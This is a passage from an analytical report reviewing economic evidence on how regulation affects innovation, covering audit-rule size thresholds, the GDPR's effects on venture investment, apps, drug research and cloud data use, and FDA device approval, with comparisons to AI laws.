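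The studies may conflict partly because they counted different things. Combined investment can rise while research falls, if easier loans pay for machinery. Patents also take years to appear, and Albuquerque and Zhu's data end soon after compliance began. But their results conflict directly for firms that were short of money, which lost the most patents in one study and invested more in the other. Albuquerque and Zhu have the cleaner comparison, so their evidence against a general fall in investment is strong, but they did not separately measure exploratory research at young companies, so their evidence against a loss there is weaker.

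### Staying under the line

Once companies knew that the exemption meant to protect small firms ended at $75 million, some deliberately stayed below that threshold. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) found that these firms invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders.

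*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) found the same avoidance at thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. In their data, companies stayed below the thresholds mainly by borrowing instead of issuing shares, without changing their operations, so avoidance may not have reduced research much. The borrowing is still risky because, according to a 2016 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, small firms are already more likely to carry heavy debts and go bankrupt.

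Ewens and colleagues used this behaviour to estimate what the rules cost firms. They counted how many more firms sat just below each threshold than in years when that threshold did not exist, then estimated how much the extra borrowing cost them. A company will accept that cost only if complying would cost more. Extended to all listed companies, the method gives a total compliance cost of 4.1% of the median firm's market value in the 2022 draft, or 4.3% in a later summary from Columbia Business School. This is a single total covering all future years, so it is not comparable with the payroll studies' figures, which are yearly shares of wages. It is also net of any benefit to the firm, such as cheaper loans.

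Even so, the rules explain little of the decline in the number of companies listing their shares. Ewens and colleagues estimate that removing Sarbanes-Oxley would raise a venture-funded firm's yearly chance of listing only from 0.95% to 0.96%, because many such firms are small enough to be exempt. Removing all the rules they studied would raise it to 1.4%, which accounts for about 7% of the decline since the 1990s.

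Other companies have since gained exemptions. According to GAO, a 2012 law exempts many newly listed companies from the auditor's check for up to five years, and in 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exempted more companies with low revenue. An SEC commissioner said that companies need "flow charts, cheat sheets, and lots of caffeine" to work out which rules apply, according to the law firm Cleary (2026).

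In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting all companies below a single $2 billion threshold from the auditor's check, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports the SEC's estimate that 80.8% of listed companies would fall below the threshold, though these companies make up only 6.5% of total public float. If the SEC adopts the plan, economists could test whether research recovers when a rule ends. Allen warns that research may not recover fully, because companies have already paid the set-up costs and may keep their cautious habits.

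### Thresholds in AI laws

AI laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also begin at size thresholds. Their effect on research will depend partly on what a firm has to do to stay below the threshold. A French manufacturer had to employ fewer people or misreport its headcount, while an American listed company could borrow. An AI developer near a computing threshold would have to train a smaller model or get the same performance from less computing power. Either choice would change the research, though the second might produce useful work on efficiency, much as the French rules encouraged automation.

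A revenue threshold is less likely to hold back a fast-growing company. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year and a company earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. Crossing a $500 million threshold then lowers its profit only if doing so adds less than $10 million in annual revenue. A company that doubles its revenue every year grows from $490 million to $500 million in about 11 days, so it is unlikely to plan its research around the threshold. A slow-growing company might turn down a minor product, as French firms did.

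The 5.7% loss estimated for France should not be applied to AI companies, because the estimate assumes a burden that grows with profits and so discourages research even at firms far above the size threshold. A duty to publish a safety plan costs a developer with $50 billion in revenue little more than it costs one with $1 billion, and it gives neither much reason to cut research.

Allen's results suggest that size is a poor guide to which firms a rule will slow down. The young companies in that study had an average market value of $564 million when the auditor's check began. An AI developer with billions in revenue may still lose money and depend on investors, which would make it young by the study's definition. A yearly report would probably change little about how its researchers work, but a rule that required formal approval before each training run would be closer to Section 404 and could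 discourage the more speculative runs.

If developers try to avoid a computing threshold, models should cluster just below it, as French firms do just below 50 employees. Researchers could detect this only if developers disclosed how much computing power they used to train each model, including models below the threshold.

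## GDPR, venture investment and new apps

The GDPR's main duties apply to firms of every size, so economists cannot study it by comparing firms on either side of a size threshold. They have measured its effect on venture capital by comparing European start-ups with American ones. For phone apps, they could find no group clearly unaffected by the law, so they compared the years before and after it.

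### American investors and European start-ups

European start-ups rely heavily on money from the United States. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined whether the GDPR reduced this investment. They combined two commercial databases, VentureXpert and Crunchbase, to get 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 in the United States and 24 EU countries, including Britain. For each deal they identified the lead investor, who usually puts in the most money and does most of the checking beforehand.

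After May 2018, the number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 20.6%, and the money in them by 13%, relative to US deals led by EU investors. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a short summary of the paper, puts the loss at about $1.6 billion a year. That figure is based on a separate estimate that the money raised in all EU deals joined by any US investor fell by 10%. Those deals brought the average EU country $55 million a month, so the fall was $5.5 million per country per month, or $1.58 billion a year across all 24 countries. EU start-ups in the data raised about $33 billion a year, so the loss was roughly 5% of their funding. The dollar figures are rough, because the paper reports a higher monthly average for US-led deals ($58.9 million) than for all deals that US investors joined, even though the first group is part of the second.

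EU investors also seem to have reduced their deals in the EU, but by less than American investors did. In the paper's detailed results, deals led by EU investors fell by 13% (significant at the 90% level), and deals with only EU investors fell by 8.8% (significant at the 95% level). However, both the paper's introduction and the NBER summary state that EU investors did not significantly reduce their deals in the EU.

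The fall was largest among firms that use the most data, as would be expected if the GDPR caused it. US-led deals fell by about 25% for start-ups labelled with terms such as "AI", "apps" or "e-commerce", and by about 15% for the rest. They also fell by about 23% for start-ups that had raised no money before the EU adopted the law, but by only 16% where an earlier lead investor was investing again. This last result is less certain, because an earlier draft, *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019), reported especially large effects on repeat investments.

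The effect faded with time. EU deals involving US investors were down by as much as 26% in the first ten months, but by only about 15% at the end of 2019. Some investors had probably been waiting to see what the law meant in practice. Yet investment did not fall between 2016 and 2018, after the EU had adopted the law but before regulators began enforcing it. Jia and colleagues suggest that investors recognised the costs only in spring 2018, when the large platforms announced new rules for the small firms that depend on them. The data end 19 months after the law took effect, which is too early to tell whether the remaining 15% decline was permanent.

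US investors also joined more deals led by European investors, which let them rely on partners who knew the local rules. According to NBER, the share of EU deals with both US and EU investors rose by 37 percentage points, but the coefficient in the paper implies at most 8, so the increase was probably much smaller.

### Data-heavy industries in the revised paper

A slowdown that hit all European start-ups, for instance because of Brexit, could also explain much of the fall in US-led deals. The 2025 revision of *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues) addresses this problem with a triple difference, which adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that don't.

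Suppose that, relative to the same industries in America, US investors' deals fall by 30 in data-heavy European industries and by 10 in other European industries. The triple difference is 20. Subtracting the 10 removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally, including any harm the GDPR did to all of them.

By this method, financing rounds with US investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries. The first version found a 19.3% fall in nearly the same kind of deal, but that figure covered all industries and included any general European slowdown. The two figures measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. The new one is better evidence that the law was responsible. The $1.6 billion estimate comes from the first version, and the revised abstract gives no dollar figure.

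The triple difference cannot rule out the effect of an American boom in data-heavy industries. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that investment in AI more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020, while it stagnated in Europe. They raise this as an objection to a study of cloud computing, but it also applies to venture capital. If US investors chose to fund American AI companies instead of European ones, their European deals would have fallen behind most in data-heavy industries, even without the GDPR.

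These results are directly relevant to AI start-ups that handle personal data, since the data-related group in the first version includes them. The results are a weaker guide to the effects of the AI Act, because its heaviest duties on applications cover only high-risk uses.

### How funding can grow and still fall behind

Martin and von Grafenstein note that venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so headlines about a collapse after the GDPR were wrong. The studies measure a fall relative to the United States, which can happen even while European funding rises, as with research spending in the earlier difference-in-differences example. If funding grew by 10% in Europe and 40% in the United States, European funding would be 21% lower than if it had matched American growth.

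That shortfall is a loss caused by the law only if Europe would otherwise have shared in the American boom. The two markets followed similar trends before 2016, which gives that assumption some support.

Comparing venture investment in Europe and the US can exaggerate Europe's loss if money moves between them, because the move lowers the European total and raises the American one. This may have happened after GDPR took effect, when US investors acting without European partners made fewer deals in the EU and more at home. Their retreat from the EU was real, but the gap between the two totals overstates what Europe lost.

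### The source of the 26% figure

Jia, Jin and Wagman have revised their estimates several times, and lobbyists and commentators have quoted the results loosely. The first estimates appeared in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), less than six months after the law took effect. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, the three researchers estimated that EU start-ups made 17.6% fewer deals and raised 39.6% less per deal, relative to the United States.

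ITIF (2018), an American technology think tank, reported that venture capital in EU technology firms had fallen by more than 50%. It appears to have multiplied the two results, since 0.824 × 0.604 is about 0.50. But the economists had estimated the effect on total funding separately and found a loss of $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million, or about 15%. The typical deal can shrink much more than total funding does if the few largest deals stay about the same size. ITIF's headline also left out that the fall was relative to the United States.

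The 26% figure comes from a later version of the same study, published in *Marketing Science* in 2021. According to INFORMS, the journal's publisher, the data covered almost a year after the law took effect. The Data Catalyst Institute, which has supported the work of two of the economists, publicised the result as a 26.1% reduction in the number of monthly EU deals. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on European economic policy, also correctly describes it as a fall in deals compared with the United States.

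In a more recent commentary, ITIF presented a figure for the number of deals as an amount of money, stating that venture capital investment in European technology firms had fallen by 26% relative to the United States. It cited *The Constitution of Innovation*, a 2025 essay by Garicano and others. None of the estimates below shows a 26% fall in money invested.

| Version | What fell, relative to the United States | Fall |
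|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2018 | Number of EU deals | 17.6% |
| The same paper | Total money raised by EU start-ups | about 15% |
| *Marketing Science*, 2021 | Number of EU deals per month | 26.1% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2025 | EU deals led by US investors | 20.6% |
| The same paper | Money in those deals | 13% |
| Jin and colleagues, revised version | Rounds with US but no EU investors, extra fall in data-heavy industries | 19.2% |

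### A million apps leave Google's store

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines products, whereas venture funding shows what investors expected of new firms. The study tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Google offers no complete list of apps, so the researchers began with a partial one, looked up each app and added any others that the store suggested as similar. They repeated the search every quarter.

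This method found only 44% of apps in the quarter they launched and the rest later, so a simple count would show launches falling at the end of the period even if they had held steady. To avoid this, the economists compared each quarter's new apps at the same age.

About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter before the GDPR, and about 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when the law took effect. The number of available apps fell by almost a million, about a third, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. App launches fell by 47%.

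Janßen and colleagues tried to use apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, as a comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps from the other six countries. They took this as a sign that the GDPR had affected developers everywhere, since it covers any app with European users. But a cause unrelated to the GDPR could have produced the same pattern.

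In a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers suggest that GDPR had some effect, but they cannot show that it halved the number of app launches.

### From missing apps to lost consumer surplus

Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in launches will eventually reduce users' consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third. Almost all of this loss comes from apps that developers never launched, because the apps that left the store had only about 3% of total usage.

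The harm from losing new apps depends on whether developers can predict which apps will succeed. If they can, higher costs stop only apps that few people would have used; otherwise, higher costs also stop some that would have become popular. After the GDPR, 47% fewer new apps launched, and new apps' share of usage was 45% lower. The missing apps would therefore have been about as popular, on average, as those that launched.

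Users who lose one app can often switch to another. The model allows for this with the formula

consumer surplus = (M/α) × ln(1 + D^(1−σ))

Here M is the number of users, α measures how strongly a higher price deters them, and D is the total appeal of all available apps. The parameter σ measures how easily one app replaces another. At σ = 1, apps are perfect substitutes, and users lose nothing when half the apps disappear. At σ = 0, the share of surplus that users lose is almost as large as the share of apps that disappear.

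The economists estimate σ, which is higher when apps are easier to replace, at 0.36. Removing 47.2% of apps at random leaves 52.8% of D. Raising 0.528 to the power of 0.64 gives about 0.66, a loss of about 34%, and the logarithm reduces the loss slightly further, to 32%. If apps were much easier to replace, with σ = 0.75, the loss would be about 13%.

The 32% estimate is based on the assumption that developers cannot predict success at all. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, somewhat less than the fall in launches, so developers must have had some ability to predict which apps would succeed. When the model allows for this, the estimated loss drops to 17.5%. A correlation of only 0.12 between predicted and actual quality is enough to cut the estimate almost in half, because a few popular apps provide much of the value. Both estimates are for a distant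 future in which newer, smaller generations of apps have replaced all those from before the law.

The estimate also leaves out the value of better privacy. Janßen and colleagues put the loss from missing apps at about $29 per user per year and the privacy gain, based on earlier research, at $1 to $11. They have little confidence in their dollar estimate of the loss, so the comparison is not enough to determine whether the law's benefits outweighed its harms.

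### Google's purge and Apple's store

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022), a response written within weeks by two computer scientists at Oxford, argues that Google removed most of the missing apps itself. On 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, 116,654 apps disappeared from the store in a single day. Another half a million had gone by the end of April. The total then held steady for some weeks before falling again from 19 May. Developers who wanted to avoid the law had little reason to leave in March, and the loss of so many apps in one day suggests that Google removed them. Janßen and colleagues could not see this pattern because they checked the store only once a quarter.

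Google had several reasons to remove apps. It was improving the software that detects copies of popular apps, and it had warned developers in 2017 that it would act against apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. The original study found that 30% of apps asking for sensitive permissions left within a quarter, compared with 16% of other apps. This is one of its best pieces of evidence, but the 2017 warning weakens it, because removing apps under that policy would have produced the same difference.

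Kollnig and Binns also blame a rule against outdated apps, which Google announced in December 2017. This is less convincing, because the articles they cite describe a requirement for new and updated apps from late 2018, which could hardly have removed old apps in spring 2018.

Apple's store is a useful comparison because the GDPR applied there but Google's policies did not. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, compared with 8% in the period before. Europe also brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue. That small share doesn't rule out the GDPR as the cause, since complying could cost more than a tiny app's total earnings. But a developer could have withdrawn only from Europe, and Janßen and colleagues found that the missing apps had also disappeared from stores outside the EU, which is easier to explain if Google removed them.

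Janßen and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Kesler, one of the four, still lists the study as a working paper, and its abstract still attributes the loss of a third of apps to the GDPR. The four economists had considered Google's policies in the paper and dismissed them because Google tightened its rules in early 2017 and late 2019, which they judged too far from May 2018 to matter. The timing of those changes does not explain the removals in March and April 2018.

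The paper's case is stronger on new apps. Launches on Apple's store also fell by about half, from roughly 200,000 a quarter in mid-2017. Kollnig and Binns attribute the fall in launches on the Play Store to Google's stricter reviews and a change in its search results, neither of which would affect Apple. Their evidence on Apple covers the total number of apps, which can stay fairly stable while launches halve if fewer old apps leave. Martin and von Grafenstein, who side with the critics, do not mention the fall in Apple's launches either.

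The claim that the GDPR drove out a third of apps therefore looks wrong, but launches of new apps did fall. The GDPR and a maturing app market are both possible causes. Launches on the Play Store kept falling after the law took effect, from about 100,000 a quarter to about 60,000 in 2020, which suggests that the law was not the only cause. If the law caused half of the original fall, the same model would give a long-run loss of about 15% of consumer surplus, or less if developers can partly predict which apps will succeed.

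Small AI products that run on another company's model resemble these apps because they are cheap to build and their success is hard to predict. A compliance cost on each product could stop many of them, including some that would have become popular. The companies that train the largest models launch few products at very high cost, so the app study is a poor guide to how they would respond.

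## GDPR and firms' own research, data use and clinical trials

Venture deals and new apps could have fallen without established firms cutting their own research, so economists have also studied companies' research budgets, clinical trials, data storage and new products. Their estimates range from a 39% fall in research spending at drug companies to no change in total innovation at German firms.

### Research spending at drug companies

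Drug companies need patients' records for much of their research, so privacy laws should affect them more than most firms. *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025), a working paper from the Finnish economic institute ETLA, followed 390 drug and biotechnology companies from 2013 to 2023. About half of the data come from companies in places where strict privacy laws took effect between 2018 and 2022, mainly the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan. The rest come from companies in countries without such a law, and about 90% of those are American.

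Koski matched companies in the two groups that had similar sales, profits and staff numbers in 2015, then used an event study, a form of difference-in-differences that gives a separate estimate for each year before and after a law takes effect. Spending in the two groups followed similar paths before the laws and showed no clear difference in the first three years. In the third year after the year of the change, the regulated companies spent 24% less than expected from the comparison group, and in the fourth year 39% less. The 95% ranges below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

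| Companies under a privacy law | Fall in research spending by year four | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 20–53% |
| Without foreign affiliates | 63% | 23–82% |
| Multinationals | 27% | 10–41% |
| Small and medium-sized | 50% | 23–68% |
| Large | 28% | 7–44% |

Koski argues that multinationals can move trials to countries with looser rules and that large firms can afford compliance teams. The pattern fits that argument and the theory of fixed costs. But the ranges are so wide that, if the estimates are independent, neither the gap between domestic firms and multinationals nor the gap between small and large firms is statistically significant at the 95% level. The "small" companies are also among the biggest research spenders in the world or the EU, so the study does not cover typical start-ups.

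### Whether a fall of 39% is plausible

Total spending on drug research suggests that the 39% estimate is too high. According to industry figures that Koski cites, spending grew by 68% in Europe between 2010 and 2022, from €27.9 billion to €47.0 billion, and by 85% in the United States. At the American growth rate, European spending would have reached €51.7 billion, so the actual figure was about 9% lower. If privacy laws had cut European spending by 39%, it would have reached about €77 billion without them, growing about twice as fast as American spending. Even a 28% cut, the estimate for large firms, would imply growth of 134% without the laws. The comparison is rough because the industry figures count research where it takes place, while Koski counts it by the company's home country.

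The share of research spending that goes to clinical trials raises a similar doubt. It was 48% in an American industry survey that Koski cites. A company with that budget would have to cancel four-fifths of its trials to cut its research spending by 39%, and cancelling all of them would not cut it by 63%. It could also cut laboratory work on drugs it no longer expected to test, but that would be a drastic response to a law that still allows trials.

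South Korea's stricter law dates from 2020 and Japan's from 2022, so the data don't cover a fourth year under either law. The 39% therefore comes entirely from Europe in 2022, and any other difference between European and American drug companies by then could have contributed to it. For example, investors put very large sums into American biotechnology during the pandemic, which probably paid for research in the following years.

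Koski points instead to the Schrems II ruling of July 2020, in which the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that more than 5,300 companies had used to send personal data to the United States. The ruling could explain why the fall came late, but it fits less well with the larger fall at companies without foreign affiliates. Those companies have no American offices to send data to, though some have American partners or suppliers.

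The sample may exaggerate the loss as well. Koski combined a list of the 2,500 companies that spend most on research worldwide with a list of the top 1,000 in the EU. An American company that cuts its research can drop out of the data, while a European company with the same budget remains on the EU list. American spending then appears to hold up better than it did. The average company appears in only six or seven of the eleven years, so companies do enter and leave the sample.

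Research spending did not fall at European makers of food, drinks, cars and general industrial goods, which use less personal data. This is Koski's best evidence for blaming privacy law, because it makes a general European slowdown an unlikely explanation, though it does not rule out a slowdown specific to the drug industry. Privacy laws may well have reduced drug research in Europe, but probably by much less than 39%.

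### Fewer clinical trials and new partners

Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao studied clinical trials by comparing drug companies that had relied heavily on EU trial sites before the GDPR with companies that had relied on them less. They count an American company with many EU sites as exposed to the GDPR, so a boom at American companies is less likely to distort the result.

According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines*, the companies most exposed to the GDPR ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials after it took effect. These trials usually test a drug in no more than a few hundred patients and give the first real indication of whether it works. The fall began immediately and persisted. Trials under the GDPR also covered fewer diseases, took longer and were less likely to be completed.

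An 18% loss of trials is easier to believe than a 39% loss of research spending. If a company spends 48% of its research budget on trials and cuts that part by 18%, its total research spending falls by about 9%. The fall in trials also came sooner than the fall in spending that Koski found. Continued spending on trials already under way could explain some delay, but not easily one of three years.

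Companies exposed to GDPR also formed fewer research partnerships with new partners but slightly more with existing ones, according to Kang and Kao's abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025). A company has usually already checked that its existing partners can protect patients' data, but a new partner still has to show that it can. The abstract attributes the fall to younger firms and reports little difference by size, while UCLA Anderson Review states that small firms lost far more partnerships than large ones. If the abstract is right, an exemption for small firms would miss some of the firms that lose most, as in Allen's research on American audit rules.

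Europe's falling share of the world's trials is weaker evidence against the GDPR. Koski cites a fall from 22% of commercial trials in 2013 to 12% in 2023, but this period begins five years before the law applied, and Europe's share falls whenever China runs more trials. Koski also cites a study by Brannon and Cotti that links the GDPR to a 47.5% drop in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health in major EU countries, even though the total number of trials in the EU rose. This suggests that the main obstacle is sending data to the United States.

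Yom-Tov and Ofran's earlier study of GDPR's effect on clinical trials is unreliable. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that it did not account for the pandemic. It also grouped EU members with countries whose privacy laws the EU recognises as adequate, even though trials fell in those countries and only levelled off in the EU.

Researchers' accounts show how the GDPR can obstruct medical work. Members of a Scandinavian research group reported that over three years they spent more time on GDPR compliance than on research. Staff at a large German university hospital wanted to share data from clinical studies but shared very little, partly because removing personal details made the data less useful. Some of the damage comes from national rules, however. In Finland, the GDPR did not harm research using medical registers, but a 2020 Finnish law on reusing health data did.

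Developers of medical AI face the same difficulty because they also need patients' records. The findings on clinical trials are much less relevant to companies that train general-purpose language models, because these companies can build their products without medical records.

### Data storage and computing

Firms can respond to a privacy law by keeping less data, which may limit what they later discover or build. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied this with records from a large cloud provider, a company that rents out storage and computing power. They compared about 16,000 firms that stored data only in Europe with a similar number that stored it only in the United States. Each comparison was between firms in the same industry with similar cloud use before the GDPR.

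In the second year after the law took effect, the European firms stored about 23% less data and did about 14% less computing than the comparison with American firms implied (the reported figures, 26% and 15%, are logarithmic approximations). These falls are relative, so firms did not necessarily delete anything. The gap was similar for firms that used only this provider, so a switch to competitors probably does not explain it. Higher European prices probably do not explain it either, because cloud prices followed the same path on both continents.

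The economists then estimated how much the law had raised the cost of using data. Their method relies on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace data with computing. An elasticity of 0.4 means that if data becomes 10% more expensive relative to computing, firms use about 4% less data per unit of computing. The rise in cost can therefore be calculated from the fall in data use. If data per unit of computing falls by 8% after a law and nothing else has changed, the cost of data rose by 0.92^(−1/0.4) − 1, or about 23%.

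By this method, the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22% on average, with increases of 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest. Demirer and colleagues estimated an average of 20% in an earlier version, which is probably where Draghi got the same number.

| In the second year or after the GDPR | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in data stored | 25% | 18% | 40% |
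| Fall in computing | 15% | 10% | 32% |
| Rise in the cost of data | 28% | 20% | 15% |
| Rise in the combined cost of data and computing | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Data and computing as a share of all costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

Production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6% because firms spend little on data. Storage makes up less than a quarter of their combined spending on data and computing, which is itself a small part of their costs. At a software firm, a 5.3% rise in 11.8% of costs adds about 0.6% to the total. These figures cover only costs that grow with the amount of data, so they exclude a data-protection officer's salary, the effect of legal uncertainty and the value of products that a firm never built.

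### Three objections to the cloud study

Martin and von Grafenstein accept that the GDPR probably obstructs the use of data, but they reject this study as evidence of it. Their first objection is that the law regulates the processing of personal data, which includes computing as well as storage. They see no reason why the law should raise the cost of storage more than the cost of computing, and the method cannot measure the cost of the law without such a difference.

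Demirer and colleagues answer that their estimate is too low if computing also became more expensive. For example, if the law raised the cost of computing by 10%, the cost of data must have risen by 35% to produce the same fall in the ratio of data to computing. This is correct as long as the law caused the fall, but the fall itself is uncertain. The ratio fell by 13% in their main comparison, but by only 3.5% to 5% when they did not allow trends to differ with firms' earlier cloud use, and those smaller falls are not statistically significant at the 95% level.

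The second objection is that manufacturers cut their data and computing most, even though they seem to use less personal data than software or service firms and complain less about the GDPR in surveys. Demirer and colleagues reply that American manufacturers use a lot of data, including records on staff and customers. They add that manufacturers need data and computing together, so they use less of both when data becomes more expensive.

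This reply is inconsistent with the paper's own numbers. Manufacturers find it hard to replace data with computing (an elasticity of 0.32) or to replace either with labour and machinery (0.17). If their output stayed the same, a 15% rise in the cost of data would lead them to store about 4% less data and barely change their computing. The measured falls were 40% for data and 32% for computing. Either manufacturers cut back for reasons the cost model leaves out, such as fear of fines, or something other than the GDPR was responsible. In both cases, the 22% is not a reliable measure of what the law costs.

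Martin and von Grafenstein's third objection is that the American AI boom could explain why cloud use grew faster there than in Europe. European cloud use still roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2022. An AI boom should widen the gap in computing more than the gap in storage, but the study found the opposite. This suggests that AI isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence isn't decisive because the study counted ordinary processor cores, while developers train most AI models on graphics chips.

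The GDPR's effect on online tracking was much less lasting. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a study in which European websites cut their use of outside web tools, such as those for advertising and visitor statistics, by about 15% just after the GDPR took effect, but use had almost returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that data collection recovered partly because regulators tolerated consent screens that push users to agree. Stricter enforcement could therefore cause a larger loss of data than these studies recorded.

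### From new products to improved ones

Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022), in *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation*, used repeated surveys of German firms to test whether the GDPR changed how much firms innovated or what kind of innovations they produced. According to Martin and von Grafenstein's summary of the results, the GDPR did not reduce total innovation up to 2020, as measured by sales of new products and savings from new processes. Sales of incremental innovations (products new to the firm but not to the market) rose by 1.8%, while sales of radical innovations fell by 0.9%. Smaller and younger firms, service firms and firms that sell to other businesses accounted for most of this shift.

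Blind and colleagues see an effect like the one in the Porter hypothesis. In their account, the law forced firms to reorganise their data, and firms noticed ways to improve existing products as they did so. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that many of the "improvements" were only changes the law required. Suppose the dental-software firm earns €400,000 a year from its booking app and rebuilds the app so that patients can give consent and delete their records. If it reports the rebuilt app as an improved product, its sales from incremental innovation rise by €400,000, even if no dentist pays more than before.

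The firms' opinions support this second explanation. Firms that described the GDPR as an obstacle to innovation also sold 1.6% more incremental innovations and 1.2% fewer radical ones. They evidently did not think the increase in incremental sales made up for the fall in radical ones. Another study, by Frey and Presidente, found more patents on privacy technology after the GDPR but no change in the total number of patents, which also suggests that firms redirected their effort instead of increasing it.

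The shift is the opposite of the one in France, where labour rules reduced only incremental patents. This may be because the French rules penalised growth, whereas the GDPR makes firms rework existing products and makes it harder to find a lawful basis for new uses of data. Part of the contrast may also arise because the French study measures innovation by patents and the GDPR study measures it by sales.

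A 0.9% fall in sales of radical innovations would do little harm if it lasted a year or two. It would matter more if it continued, because later products build on today's new ones. The data end too early to show whether it did.

### AI patents and American banks

Developers could respond to privacy law by inventing AI that needs less data. Frey and Presidente (2024, reviewed by Martin and von Grafenstein) looked for evidence of this in patents up to 2021. They separated methods that need large data sets, such as deep learning, from methods that need less, such as hand-written rules, artificial data and transfer learning, which adapts an existing model to a new task. After 2017, EU companies filed 1.6% more patents on data-saving methods and 1.5% fewer on data-intensive ones. Their total AI patenting fell by 1.1% after 2018.

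The changes are in the direction one would expect if data became harder to use, but they are small. American companies remained far ahead in both kinds of patent, so the law did not give Europe a lead in data-saving AI. The study ends before ChatGPT and the rapid growth of products built on large language models. Today a European start-up can often adapt a model that another company has trained, so lacking its own data is less of a handicap in some fields than it was in 2021.

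Cao and Kretschmer (2025) found that the GDPR may have helped some companies to adopt AI. They studied 11 large American financial corporations and measured each one's exposure to the law by its share of the European market. Five years after the GDPR took effect, the more exposed corporations had invested more in AI and had more AI projects that increased revenue. Cao and Kretschmer argue that the law made them do expensive work they had been putting off. A bank has to find out where it keeps its data, put the data in a standard form and control who can use it, both to comply with the GDPR and to train a useful model.

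The explanation is plausible, but 11 companies are too few to establish it. The more exposed companies also had larger increases in revenue and profits, so they may simply have had more money for AI. Martin and von Grafenstein add that these companies are rich, have plenty of their own data, and could apply what they learned from the GDPR to their work in the United States, where the rules are looser. Small European firms have none of these advantages.

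The law also led to new technology by creating a market for software that helps companies comply, such as tools that track consent and map where data is stored. But American firms dominate this market. The GDPR made companies in North America buy such software too, and European developers had less venture funding and a fragmented home market.

### Martin and von Grafenstein's verdict

Martin and von Grafenstein concluded in their review that the GDPR has a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe, despite some gains. They had expected modest effects and had planned to call the review "Much Ado about Little". They think medical and university research may be among the areas hit hardest.

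There is good evidence for the direction of this verdict, but not for its size. The studies of innovation itself that Martin and von Grafenstein accept mostly found changes of one or two percent. The larger numbers come from opinion surveys and from venture funding, which affects innovation only indirectly. Martin and von Grafenstein acknowledge that most measured effects are small, but reply that the data stop around 2021 and that the damage may grow. That is possible, but they support it with the rise in Bitkom's survey figures, which is unreliable.

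They also know of no study that systematically links the burden of complying with the GDPR to innovation. Koski recorded whether a company's home country had a strict law, and Kang and Kao recorded how much the company had relied on European trial sites, but neither measure shows what the company spent on compliance. A drug company might have cut its research because lawyers and paperwork used up the budget, or because it could no longer obtain patients' data at any price.

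The two reviewers disagree about reform. Martin wants to loosen the limits on collecting, using and sharing data, and expects that easing the paperwork alone would achieve little. Von Grafenstein believes that the law already allows most research but firms and regulators read it too cautiously, so clearer guidance and simpler procedures would help more. To find out who is right, researchers would need each firm's compliance hours and research output, and a record of the projects it dropped and why.

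## Approval before sale and supervised testing

A software firm can usually launch a product under the GDPR without asking a regulator first, but an American maker of medical devices often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a device, and again for many later changes. Economists have used decades of FDA records to measure how these requirements affect research. Several regulators now let firms test products on real customers before full approval.

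### Three classes of medical device

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a Class I device generally only has to register its facility. A Class II device usually goes through a 510(k) review, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A Class III device needs full approval based on clinical evidence. The FDA puts markedly new kinds of device in Class III because nobody knows their risks yet. Since 1997, makers of these devices have been able to ask for a lower class.

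Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites average costs of $24 million and a ten-month delay for the Class II route, and $75 million for Class III. These figures are rough because they come from a survey in which 204 mostly young companies reported their own costs, but they are hundreds of times the €29,000 that the CEPS team forecast for a high-risk system under the AI Act. Research on devices is therefore a good guide to AI products that need medical approval, but it probably overstates the effect of milder AI rules.

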